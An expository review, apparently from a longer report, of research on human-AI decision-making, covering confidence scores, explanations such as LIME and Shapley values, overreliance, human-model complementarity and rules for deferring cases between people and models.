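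If bad scores mislead people, it may be better to show none. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, tested this by having 135 people classify blurry images with help from one of three models. Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate model, made no significant difference with the middle one, and lowered the odds by 23% with the least accurate. The least accurate model was also the worst calibrated. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that poor calibration explains the drop, but they could not separate its effect from that of low accuracy. The confidence display also highlighted several possible answers instead of one, so some of the effect may have come from seeing the alternatives.

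Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in 2022 that people sometimes make better decisions when a model appears more confident than it should. Fregosi and colleagues attribute this to people's difficulty interpreting probabilities. But Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the 2022 study did not examine how people respond to inflated scores over time. Users who find out that scores are inflated may stop believing even the accurate ones.

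### Confidence from language models

It is less clear what the confidence score should be for a language model. Developers can use token probabilities, the probabilities the model gives to the pieces of text it produces, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Most users see neither and have to judge the answer by its wording, which can sound sure or hesitant for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

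The first two methods can give very different results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person described a piece and a model had to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The model's token probabilities averaged 97%, but it chose the right piece only 53% of the time. When the researchers asked it to state how likely each piece was to be correct, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 44 points to 15. The stated probabilities still separated right choices from wrong ones rather poorly, with an AUC of 0.65.

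The stated probabilities also missed an important source of error. Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and found that the models appropriately reported more uncertainty when descriptions were vague. But adding pieces that looked like the right one raised the error rate from 19% to 50% and barely changed the stated uncertainty. A user who relied on these probabilities would get little warning when mix-ups were most likely.

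Weak separation is a wider problem for language models. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), these models can be good at estimating how often they are wrong overall but much worse at identifying which answers are wrong. The paper cites an average AUC of 0.79, across 30 combinations of model and task, for a method that generates several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. It also gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To bring errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

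Users often get less information than the model's scores contain. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared three language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. The models' scores were a better guide to accuracy than the judgments of people who read the models' usual explanations. The gap narrowed for all three models when the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the change did more than make them cautious. Their confidence was still generally less well calibrated than the models'.

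Language models don't reliably produce such wording on their own. In the puzzle study, only 3.5% to 16.7% of their turns included a request for clarification, depending on the model, and their messages often just repeated the person's vague description. To test how this affects people's judgment, Poelitz and colleagues had 210 people read recorded exchanges and judge whether the model had picked the right piece. When people saw the original messages but not the puzzle board, they accepted 78% of the wrong choices and could not tell them from the right ones.

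The researchers then rewrote the messages to describe the chosen piece precisely and added an expression of doubt wherever they knew the choice was wrong. Acceptance of wrong choices fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the right ones. No real system could place expressions of doubt this accurately, because that requires knowing which choices are wrong.

Poelitz and colleagues therefore also tried adding expressions of doubt where the model's own stated probabilities were most uncertain. Those probabilities identified wrong choices with an AUC of only about 0.55, so many of the doubts appeared where the model's choice was right. People deferred to the doubts anyway, and their decisions did not improve. The researchers concluded that doubts placed this way can do more harm than good.

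## The case for explaining individual predictions

A confidence score of 90% doesn't show someone who disagrees with a prediction where the model may have gone wrong. Supporters of local explanations want to show people the reasons behind each prediction. Someone who knows the subject may then notice a bad reason and reject the prediction, even if its score is high.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make this argument with the example of a doctor. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation shows that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction, while the lack of fatigue counted against it. The doctor knows how much those symptoms should matter and can accept or reject the prediction on that basis. If the explanation included the patient's ID number, the doctor would see at once that something was wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues cite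 a medical dataset in which ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome. A model that used them would look accurate on that dataset but fail on new patients.

Explaining individual predictions is meant to help people decide whether to act on a particular prediction and whether to trust the model at all. The best-known evidence for this concerns trust in the model.

### The husky and the snow

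Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the model learned to predict "wolf" whenever it detected snow or a light background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

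The students said whether they would trust the model and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing which parts of each photograph had most influenced the prediction. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, but probably not most.

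The students had found a flaw in the whole model, but they could not have used the explanations to tell which predictions were wrong. The ten photographs were split evenly between wolves and huskies, so the model must have answered "wolf" five times, for four wolves and one husky, relying on snow each time. Anyone who rejected every prediction based on snow would have rejected four correct answers along with the wrong one. A person could pick out the error only by recognising the husky, and someone who can do that doesn't need the model.

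Finding such a flaw still helps whoever decides whether to use the model. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94.0% of the posts they had held back for testing, partly because it had learned irrelevant words such as "Posting" from the message headers, but on only 57.3% of new web pages. A version trained without many of those words scored lower on the old posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Crowdworkers who compared explanations from the two classifiers were good at choosing the one that did better on the web pages, even though its test accuracy was lower.

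Ribeiro and colleagues tested trust in single predictions only with simulated users. They labelled a random quarter of a model's inputs untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those inputs changed it. Their explanations identified such predictions better than three alternatives did. But a prediction can depend on an untrustworthy input and still be right, as with the wolves in snow, so the experiment did not test whether explanations help people catch errors.

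### Kinds of local explanation

**Feature attribution** gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a case, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions, giving the most influence to the copies most like the original, and displays the few words with the largest weights. The weights describe how the model behaves near this case, so the same word may matter much less in another.

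**Similar examples** are past cases with known outcomes, like those that reduced overreliance in the small income study by Chen and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Carrie Cai and colleagues in which people discovered more of a model's limitations when the examples came from alternative answers than from the intended one.

**Counterfactuals** describe a change to the case that would have changed the prediction, such as "if the applicant had earned $3,000 more, the model would have predicted repayment". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss using them to understand a decision, contest it and alter future decisions. Those uses mostly matter to the person affected by the decision. The person making the decision can use a counterfactual as a warning, because if a trivial change would flip the prediction,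 the case was close to the model's cutoff.

**Written rationales** are reasons in ordinary prose, now usually written by a language model. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied them in trivia tournaments between teams of experienced players. Each team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and rationales, and then gave a final answer. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%, so the wrong answer had the higher score. But the rationale for carbon had the right method with an arithmetic error. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so a reader who redid the sum would get 7, which is nitrogen.

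This is the strongest form of the argument for explanations, because the rationale contained a step that people could check. Across the tournaments, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when a rationale cited specific clues from the question. But Gor and colleagues did not vary the rationales experimentally, so the ones that cited clues may have differed in other ways. They also found that coherent reasoning was among the best predictors of a right answer, while players' choices depended more on surface features such as quotations.

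### How to calculate a Shapley value

The 2020 income experiment's bar charts, which did not calibrate trust, showed Shapley values, which come from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a form of them called SHAP. Suppose a model uses only marital status and occupation to predict whether someone has a high income, and the person is a married executive.

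| What the model knows (invented figures) | Predicted chance of high income |
|---|---|
| Neither attribute | 0.24 |
| Married | 0.45 |
| Executive | 0.48 |
| Married and executive | 0.75 |

The two attributes together raise the chance by 0.51. How much of the rise is attributed to "married" depends on the order in which the attributes are added. If "married" comes first, it adds 0.45 − 0.24 = 0.21. If it comes after "executive", it adds 0.75 − 0.48 = 0.27. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 0.24. "Executive" adds 0.24 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.27. The two values sum to 0.51, so a chart that starts at 0.24 and adds both bars ends at the prediction of 0.75.

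The average is necessary because the attributes interact. Separately they would add 0.21 and 0.24, or 0.45 in all, and the other 0.06 appears only when the model has both. The Shapley method splits that 0.06 equally between them. Eight attributes can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so software often estimates the values instead of going through every combination.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for explanations that add up contributions in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must sum to the prediction, a missing input must get a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof does not specify how to calculate a prediction when some inputs are unknown. A developer could average over everyone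 in the data, or only over people who share the known inputs, and the two methods can give different bars for the same prediction.

### Why the bars hide uncertainty

Consider three people for whom a model starts at the same 0.24 and uses four attributes.

| Contribution (invented figures) | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | +0.08 | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Executive | +0.09 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
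| Age | +0.05 | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Education | +0.05 | −0.12 | +0.03 |
| Predicted chance of high income | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

The model is almost undecided about both A and B, but their charts look very different. A's bars are all short, while B's are long and partly cancel out. The model is nearly certain about C, yet B's chart looks more like C's than A's, because B and C have the same two longest bars. To tell B from C, a user has to add all four bars to the starting point of 0.24.

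Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning don't do this, and instead look at whether the main reasons make sense. In two low-confidence charts that they reproduce, marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income. Being married is a sensible reason to predict a higher household income, and it would often appear behind confident predictions too. The students could spot that snow was a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, but a prediction made for a sensible reason can still be wrong.

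A designer could print the total so that users don't have to add up the bars, but the total is the model's predicted chance, from which the confidence score follows directly. The individual bars can improve on that score only if they help the person judge whether this prediction is right. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that any explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the prediction, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the form of explanation.

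### When people bother to check

Even where people can verify a prediction, they may not think it worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice that people make, perhaps without realizing it, by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of their options. A person can do the task alone, check the model's prediction, or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes almost no effort but risks an error. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be the better option.

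Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents and the model is right 80% of the time. Accepting every prediction earns 40 cents on average. If checking always leads to the right answer, it earns 50 cents, so it is worthwhile only when the effort feels like a cost of less than 10 cents. With these invented figures:

- In a hard task, an explanation that cuts the cost of checking from 30 cents to 5 turns people who would have accepted the prediction into people who check it.
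- An explanation that is itself hard to follow, and cuts the cost only from 30 cents to 25, changes nothing.
- In an easy task, where checking costs 3 cents anyway, people check with or without an explanation.

The same calculation suggests that people will check more when a right answer is worth more, and less when the model is more accurate. If the model were right 98% of the time, checking would be worthwhile only if it cost less than one cent.

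Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people and a simulated AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the AI's choice of exit, while others also saw its proposed path highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The main comparison used 340 people, half with highlighted paths and half without. The researchers then recruited 170 more, who read the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze, and compared them with the people who had seen it highlighted. A separate group of 114 worked on hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer.

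| Comparison | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of prediction only, easy mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| The same, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| The same, hard mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, medium mazes | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| The same, hard mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
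| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The estimates are on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points, and 0 means no difference. The interval is the range that very probably contains the true effect. Highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, and again in the bonus experiment (2.47, with an interval of 1.72 to 3.36). In an exploratory analysis, they also made decisions in the hard mazes more accurate. Written directions were no better than the prediction alone, as the account predicts for explanations that take a lot of effort to follow.

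The evidence that explanations help only in hard tasks is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected a benefit in the medium mazes but did not find one. However, the intervals for the easy and medium mazes both include 1.74, the estimate for the hard mazes, so the benefit could have been just as large in the easier mazes.

To see whether people valued the explanations, the researchers had 76 other people choose repeatedly between 100 credits for solving a maze with the prediction alone and a smaller payment for solving it with an explanation too. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This supports the idea that people value an explanation for the effort it saves.

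In a small exploratory test with hard mazes, 15 people saw the highlighted path turn blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. But the researchers could mark the errors only because they had created them. Someone designing a display for a real model does not know which predictions are wrong.

Mazes also suit the account unusually well, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, and following it takes much less work than searching the maze. An income chart has nothing like the walls to check a prediction against. Adding up its eight bars may be no easier than weighing the eight attributes directly, and someone who adds them correctly still won't know what the individual earns. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley charts and example-based explanations do not necessarily show whether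 a prediction is true.

People may also fail to check when checking is easy. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, some participants accepted answers unchecked although they had fact-checking tools, and some checked an answer with the same chatbot that had given it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) suggests that whether people check depends on what others do, as well as on the effort and benefit to themselves. In its computer simulation, users copied one another, and making checking easier did not by itself reduce the harm from overreliance because users were still influenced by others who did not check. Overreliance did fall when users could see others checking, though the simulation has not yet been fitted to data from real users.

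## The case that the person's own knowledge decides the outcome

Confidence scores and explanations both give a person more information about the model's prediction. Some researchers think neither can help much unless the person is right in some of the cases where the model is wrong. Otherwise, they can't correct any of the model's errors, so the best they can do is follow it every time, whatever scores or explanations they see.

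Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, complain that many experiments gave people no chance to add anything. Some gave untrained crowdworkers tasks that require expertise, and others ruled out the possibility of people knowing something the model did not. The 2020 income experiment came close to doing both. Its participants had little practice at guessing incomes, and removing marital status from the model lowered its accuracy by only one point.

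### Two people with the same average

Suppose a model sorts its predictions into five equal bands by confidence, and its scores are perfectly calibrated. Anna and Ben are each right in 65% of cases overall.

| Accuracy (invented figures) | Model | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 55% | 50% | 75% |
| Second band | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Middle band | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| Fourth band | 85% | 72% | 60% |
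| Highest band | 95% | 81% | 55% |
| Average | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| Best joint decision | – | 75% | 80% |

The cases that are hard for the model are also hard for Anna, and she is less accurate than the model in every band. She should therefore always follow it, which gives a joint accuracy of 75%. Ben is most accurate in the bands where the model is least accurate, so he should decide the two lowest bands himself and follow the model in the other three. This gives a joint accuracy of (75 + 70 + 75 + 85 + 95) ÷ 5 = 80%.

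A study that reported only average accuracy would make Anna and Ben look identical. The confidence scores raise Ben's accuracy by five percentage points because he needs them to know when to take over, but they don't help Anna. She could improve on the model only if she knew something more specific, such as which of her answers within a band are right.

### How shared errors limit the joint decision

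A person who chooses between their own answer and the model's will be wrong whenever both answers are wrong. Joint accuracy therefore cannot exceed one minus the chance that both are wrong. For a person who is right 65% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time, this ceiling depends on how much their errors overlap:

- If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75% of cases, and the ceiling is about 91%.
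- If the person is wrong whenever the model is, both are wrong in 25% of cases, and the ceiling is 75%, the same as the model's accuracy.

A low ceiling means there is little to gain, but a high ceiling doesn't necessarily mean there is much to gain, because some of the person's right answers may be luck. In a yes-or-no task, a coin toss is right in half of the cases where a model that is 75% accurate is wrong. The pair therefore has a ceiling of 87.5%, even though nobody could improve on the model by consulting the coin. Anna's case is a milder version of this problem. If her errors and the model's are independent within each band, their ceiling is about 90%, but the confidence score never gives her a reason to overrule the model.

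The ceiling also applies only to choosing between two existing answers. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 25 cases, in which the model gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. Always choosing the better answer would still leave those 5 errors. But when there are more than two possible answers, people may reach one that neither they nor the model started with. In the paper's hypothetical example, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and a model finds no cancer. If the radiologist learns which part of the scan the model relied on, they may realise that the tumour is benign.

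### How much overlap is too much?

The ceiling assumes that somebody always knows which answer to pick. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to work out what is possible without that assumption. They consider yes-or-no decisions and any rule that produces a final answer from the person's and the model's answers and confidence levels. They also assume that each party's evidence about a case is normally distributed, with the same spread whether the true answer is yes or no.

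Under those assumptions, they state a theorem that some rule can beat both the person and the model if and only if the correlation between the two parties' errors is below a certain threshold. The theorem does not cover people who talk a case through and come up with a new answer.

When the two parties are equally accurate and only slightly better than chance, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. Guo and colleagues give the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. Combining their opinions can help if their errors have a correlation of 0.40, but probably cannot if the correlation is 0.80.

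These specific thresholds are doubtful. The formula is exact only near 50% accuracy, so it does not really apply to the radiologists. For a person with 65% accuracy and a model with 75%, it gives a threshold of 1.11. No correlation can exceed 1, so this pair should always be able to improve on the model alone. But if the person is wrong whenever the model is, which is a correlation of about 0.79, the pair cannot get past 75%. Guo and colleagues also write that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder to achieve, although their approximate threshold rises with accuracy, which would make it easier.

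The published outline of the proof also has a gap. When two equally accurate radiologists disagree, following the more confident one will beat relying on either alone, as long as the more confident one is right in more than half of those cases. The outline does not show why this becomes impossible at a correlation of 0.75. Guo and colleagues leave the full derivation to a longer version. For now, their paper better supports the general claim that overlapping errors reduce the possible gain than any particular cutoff.

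Other recent theory also supports this view. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which allows for people who count shared evidence twice, finds that the more information the person and the model share, the narrower the range of model ability over which the pair can outperform both of them. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives its own conditions on the correlation between human and model errors and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had limited effect.

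### Different information and different skill

Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to two sources. One is information that only one party has. A radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical records, while a model may have only the scan. The other is different skills in using the same information. A model may detect small variations in an image that people miss, while people can often learn a task from a few examples and draw on a lifetime of experience with the physical and social world.

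A developer may be able to remove the radiologist's advantage in information by giving the model the missing records, which could also help the model perform better without the radiologist. An advantage in skill is harder to remove, because the model already has the data and would have to learn to use it differently.

Rastogi and colleagues add that people may disagree with a model because their aims differ from the one it was trained for. A banker deciding on a loan may care about keeping a client as well as avoiding a default. Developers also often train models on a convenient substitute for what people care about. Rastogi and colleagues cite a hospital tool that used the cost of patients' care to predict how much care they needed, which led to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. A doctor who overruled this tool because a patient was sicker than their past costs suggested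 might have been right, but an experiment that used costs as the true outcome would have counted the override as an error.

### Giving people information the model lacks

Hemmer and colleagues tested the effect of extra information by asking people to estimate the prices of 15 houses. They trained a model on each house's street, city, size, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw those details, and some also saw a photograph of the house. Participants made their own estimate, saw the model's, and then gave a final one. The researchers analysed the results of 101 people, 48 of whom had seen the photographs.

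| Average error | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Participants with the model | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Better of the two estimates for each house | $120,085 | $101,110 |

With the model's help, participants who had photographs beat the model alone by about $15,000, a statistically significant difference. Those without photographs beat it by only about $3,000, which could easily have been chance. On their own, both groups were much less accurate than the model, so a person doesn't need to be better overall to contribute something useful.

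The last row of the table shows how much better participants could have done by always picking the closer estimate. By moving towards their own estimates when those were closer, participants with photographs captured 45% of that potential gain, compared with 34% for those without. But they lost some of it through adjustments that made the final estimate worse. So the photographs gave people more to contribute, and people used a larger share of it.

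This advantage existed because Hemmer and colleagues withheld the photographs from the model. A developer could train a model to use them, and participants might then have little to add.

If people don't know what the model is missing, telling them might help. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 664 people and another house-price task. Participants saw eight features of each house and the model's predicted price. The model did not have the rating of the house's material and finish, the number of full bathrooms or the type of heating. Leaving out these three features mattered far more than leaving out marital status had in the 2020 study. By the researchers' measure, the model was about 70% accurate, against 81% for a version with all eight features.

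One group was not told about the missing features, another was told once at the start, and the third was told at the start and also saw a reminder beside every house, with the missing features highlighted. Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, and then estimated 12 more without feedback.

The repeated reminders changed how people combined the information. Participants with a lot of experience browsing homes had tended to rely less on the model. With the reminders, their estimates fitted a combination of the model's prediction and the missing features much more closely. One person said they assumed the model had used average values for the features it lacked, then adjusted the price up or down. This is a sensible way to use information the model doesn't have, because it avoids counting the other five features twice.

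However, the reminders did not make people significantly more accurate. All three groups beat the model by an average of $17,841 per house. The single notice at the start increased errors among less experienced participants, perhaps because it encouraged them to adjust the price without helping them judge by how much.

Holstein and colleagues suggest that people may not have needed the reminders. With only eight features to look at and feedback during practice, even the group without reminders learned to use the material rating and the number of bathrooms. Reminders might help more in a hospital or a welfare office, where there is much more to look at and outcomes may take months to appear. The study also had no group that worked without the model, so it does not show whether people did better with the model than they would have done alone.

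### Changing what the model is good at

Hemmer and colleagues' other experiment tested skill. It compared models that were equally accurate but whose skills overlapped with people's to different degrees, which is close to the comparison the 2020 income study lacked. Participants sorted 15 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car or airplane. The researchers trained one model in the usual way and another with people's answers as well as the correct ones, so that the second would learn to correctly classify images that people found difficult. They then chose photographs on which both models had an error rate of 26.7%.

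| Result | Usual model | Complementary model |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 70.0% right | 70.5% right |
| Model alone | 73.3% right | 73.3% right |
| Person or model right | 79.7% | 98.1% |
| People with the model | 75.3% right | 85.4% right |

Reducing the overlap raised joint accuracy by ten points, although neither the people nor the model became noticeably more accurate. This is strong evidence that overlap matters in itself. It also shows that people can use a complementary model well when they can recognise its mistakes, such as when it calls something they can plainly see is a dog a chair.

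The ten points probably overstate what a developer could gain by training a model this way. Across all the test images, the complementary model was wrong 33.8% of the time and the usual one 26.7%, but Hemmer and colleagues chose the 15 photographs in a way that removed this disadvantage. In practice, a developer would have to weigh the lower accuracy against the better fit with people's skills.

*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) describes an experiment with distorted photographs in which people also did well. The 132 participants each sorted 256 images, with a model's help on 192 of them. Depending on the group, the model was less accurate than people, about as accurate or more accurate. All three models improved people's decisions, even the one that was less accurate than they were. Tejeda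 Lemus and colleagues estimated how accurate people would have been if they had always known whether to trust themselves or the model, and people's actual accuracy came close to that limit.

They suggest three reasons:

- People are experts at recognising everyday objects and have a good sense of when they can do it.
- Participants had to rate their confidence in every answer, which may have made them think about how good their evidence was.
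- Participants learned the right answer after every image, so they could find out when the model was reliable.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues did not vary these conditions, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. They acknowledge that immediate feedback is often unavailable in real work. A doctor may have the expertise but not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right.

The estimated limit is also not strict. The display shaded every category the model rated as possible, which may have helped some people reach a correct answer that neither they nor the model would have given first.

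### Measuring what a person adds

Before pairing people with a model, an organisation would want to know whether their decisions contain anything useful that the model's predictions do not. Comparing average accuracy can't answer this, as Anna and Ben show, and the ceiling can't either, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* proposes a more direct measure, based on an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of signals goes with each outcome. Applied to a person's decisions, it has three steps:

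1. Calculate the best average payoff the ideal decision-maker could get from the model's predictions alone.
2. Calculate the best average payoff from the model's predictions and the person's decisions together.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second.

To estimate the value of the information that a person adds, the researchers use real records to train one algorithm to predict outcomes from the model's predictions alone and another to predict them from the model's predictions and the person's input. The estimate is the difference between the payoffs of the best decisions under each algorithm. The true value would be zero if the person's input were a coin toss. The researchers recommend checking the algorithms on data held back from training, because an algorithm with more inputs can otherwise look better just by fitting noise.

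A person who is less accurate than the model can still improve decisions. In the hypothetical case of the loan officer who doubted 20 applicants with high scores, the officer alone would judge 134 of the 200 applicants correctly. The ideal decision-maker would judge 140 correctly using only the model's scores, and 144 using the officer's opinions as well.

The researchers applied the method to chest X-rays, using blood-test results as the true outcomes. Radiologists' written reports added information to the predictions of all five image models they tested, and each model added information to the reports. This suggests that radiologists and models could improve on each other. It doesn't show why the reports contained extra information. The radiologists may have known more about the patients, or they may have read the same images better.

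The measure can also show how much information people fail to use. In data from 5,524 people judging whether videos were deepfakes, a model's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and unaided people's decisions contained about 15%. After people had seen the model's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, although an ideal decision-maker with access to those predictions would have reached at least 65%.

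People can also find it hard to use information that only the model has. In the same researchers' house-price experiment, with 421 people, one of two equally accurate models had two extra features, which the researchers labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could not interpret them. That model reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points and the other by 6.0, so the extra information made almost no difference overall. When the researchers highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked, the reduction was 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 for people who saw an ordinary Shapley explanation of the same model.

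### People who know more but decide worse

The deepfake result supports the objection that unique knowledge is no use to people who cannot tell when to apply it. The psychologist Paul Meehl wrote about "broken leg" cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that a formula leaves out. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely overrule it. However, people may also overrule a formula because of a fact that they wrongly think is decisive.

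In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) state this as a condition for yes-or-no decisions in which the model is more accurate than the person and the person never abandons an answer they share with the model. The joint decisions are then more accurate than either the person's or the model's alone if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. This follows from the earlier sum for the number of correct joint decisions.

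They compared this with the results of seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a model's answer and then decided. The percentages below come from their counts. An override means the clinician disagreed with the model and kept their own answer.

| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Clinicians with model | Clinician or model right | Right and wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
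| Knee injuries, MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 94.6% | 202 and 238 |
| Heart rhythms, ECG | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 79.9% | 71 and 102 |
| Bleeding, endoscopy | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 92.9% | 410 and 649 |
| Bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 89.7% | 336 and 350 |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 95.1% | 45 and 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 94.6% | 494 and 345 |
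| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 87.0% | 954 and 251 |

In four of the seven studies, most overrides were wrong, and the clinicians would have done better to follow the model every time. Errors shared by the clinicians and the model cannot explain this. In the knee study, the radiologist and the model were both wrong in only 83 of 1,548 decisions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given an accuracy of nearly 95%, but the radiologists reached 77%.

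Campagner and colleagues' counts from those four studies suggest that clinicians were too reluctant to give up their own answers. When they were wrong and the model was right, they kept their answer between 59% and 84% of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong model makes people less inclined to correct it. But clinicians who were right when the model was wrong kept their answer between 85% and 91% of the time, so they had not stopped correcting it.

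All four of those studies simulated the model, and clinicians may have had good reason to distrust some of its answers. In the three studies where the joint decision beat both the clinicians and the model, the clinicians were initially at least slightly more accurate than the model, and two of the three used real systems. The spinal study was also an exception to the rule that people keep answers they share with the model. Clinicians rejected 10 wrong shared answers and 16 right ones, but their other corrections more than made up for the net loss of six.

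Overruling a model well becomes harder as the model improves, even if the person's knowledge stays the same, because there are fewer errors to catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor catches 40% of a model's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its right predictions. If the model is right in 75 of 100 cases, the doctor corrects 10 errors and introduces 3.75, a net gain of about six right decisions. If the model is right in 95 of 100 cases, the same doctor corrects 2 errors and introduces 4.75, a net loss of nearly three.

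## The case for assigning each decision to the person or the model

If people often overrule a model for the wrong reasons, an organisation can set a rule in advance for which cases the model decides alone and which the person decides. A doctor who does more harm than good by second-guessing a very accurate model would then decide only the cases where the doctor is likely to do better than the model.

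The argument depends on people combining advice badly. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, automation is never the best choice for someone who perfectly combines the model's information with their own, because that person always adds something. But when people double-count the evidence they share with the model, the model alone does better than a person with its help once it passes a certain level of ability. If the person and the model share most of their information, the model reaches that level as soon as it becomes more capable than the person.

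### Selective automation

The simplest rule uses the confidence score:

1. Run the model on past cases with known outcomes and recalibrate its scores if they are too high or too low.
2. Find out how accurate people are in cases with each score.
3. Set a threshold above which the model is more accurate than people.
4. In new cases, let the model's answer stand if its score is above the threshold, and give the rest to a person, with or without the model's answer.

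In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) mention content moderation as a real use. An algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest.

Researchers had long studied a version of this called rejection learning, in which a model may decline to answer. Training minimises the model's errors plus a fixed penalty for each case it declines. Without the penalty, the model could avoid all errors by never answering. But a fixed penalty doesn't account for the possibility that whoever takes over is better at some of the declined cases than others.

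### Learning to defer

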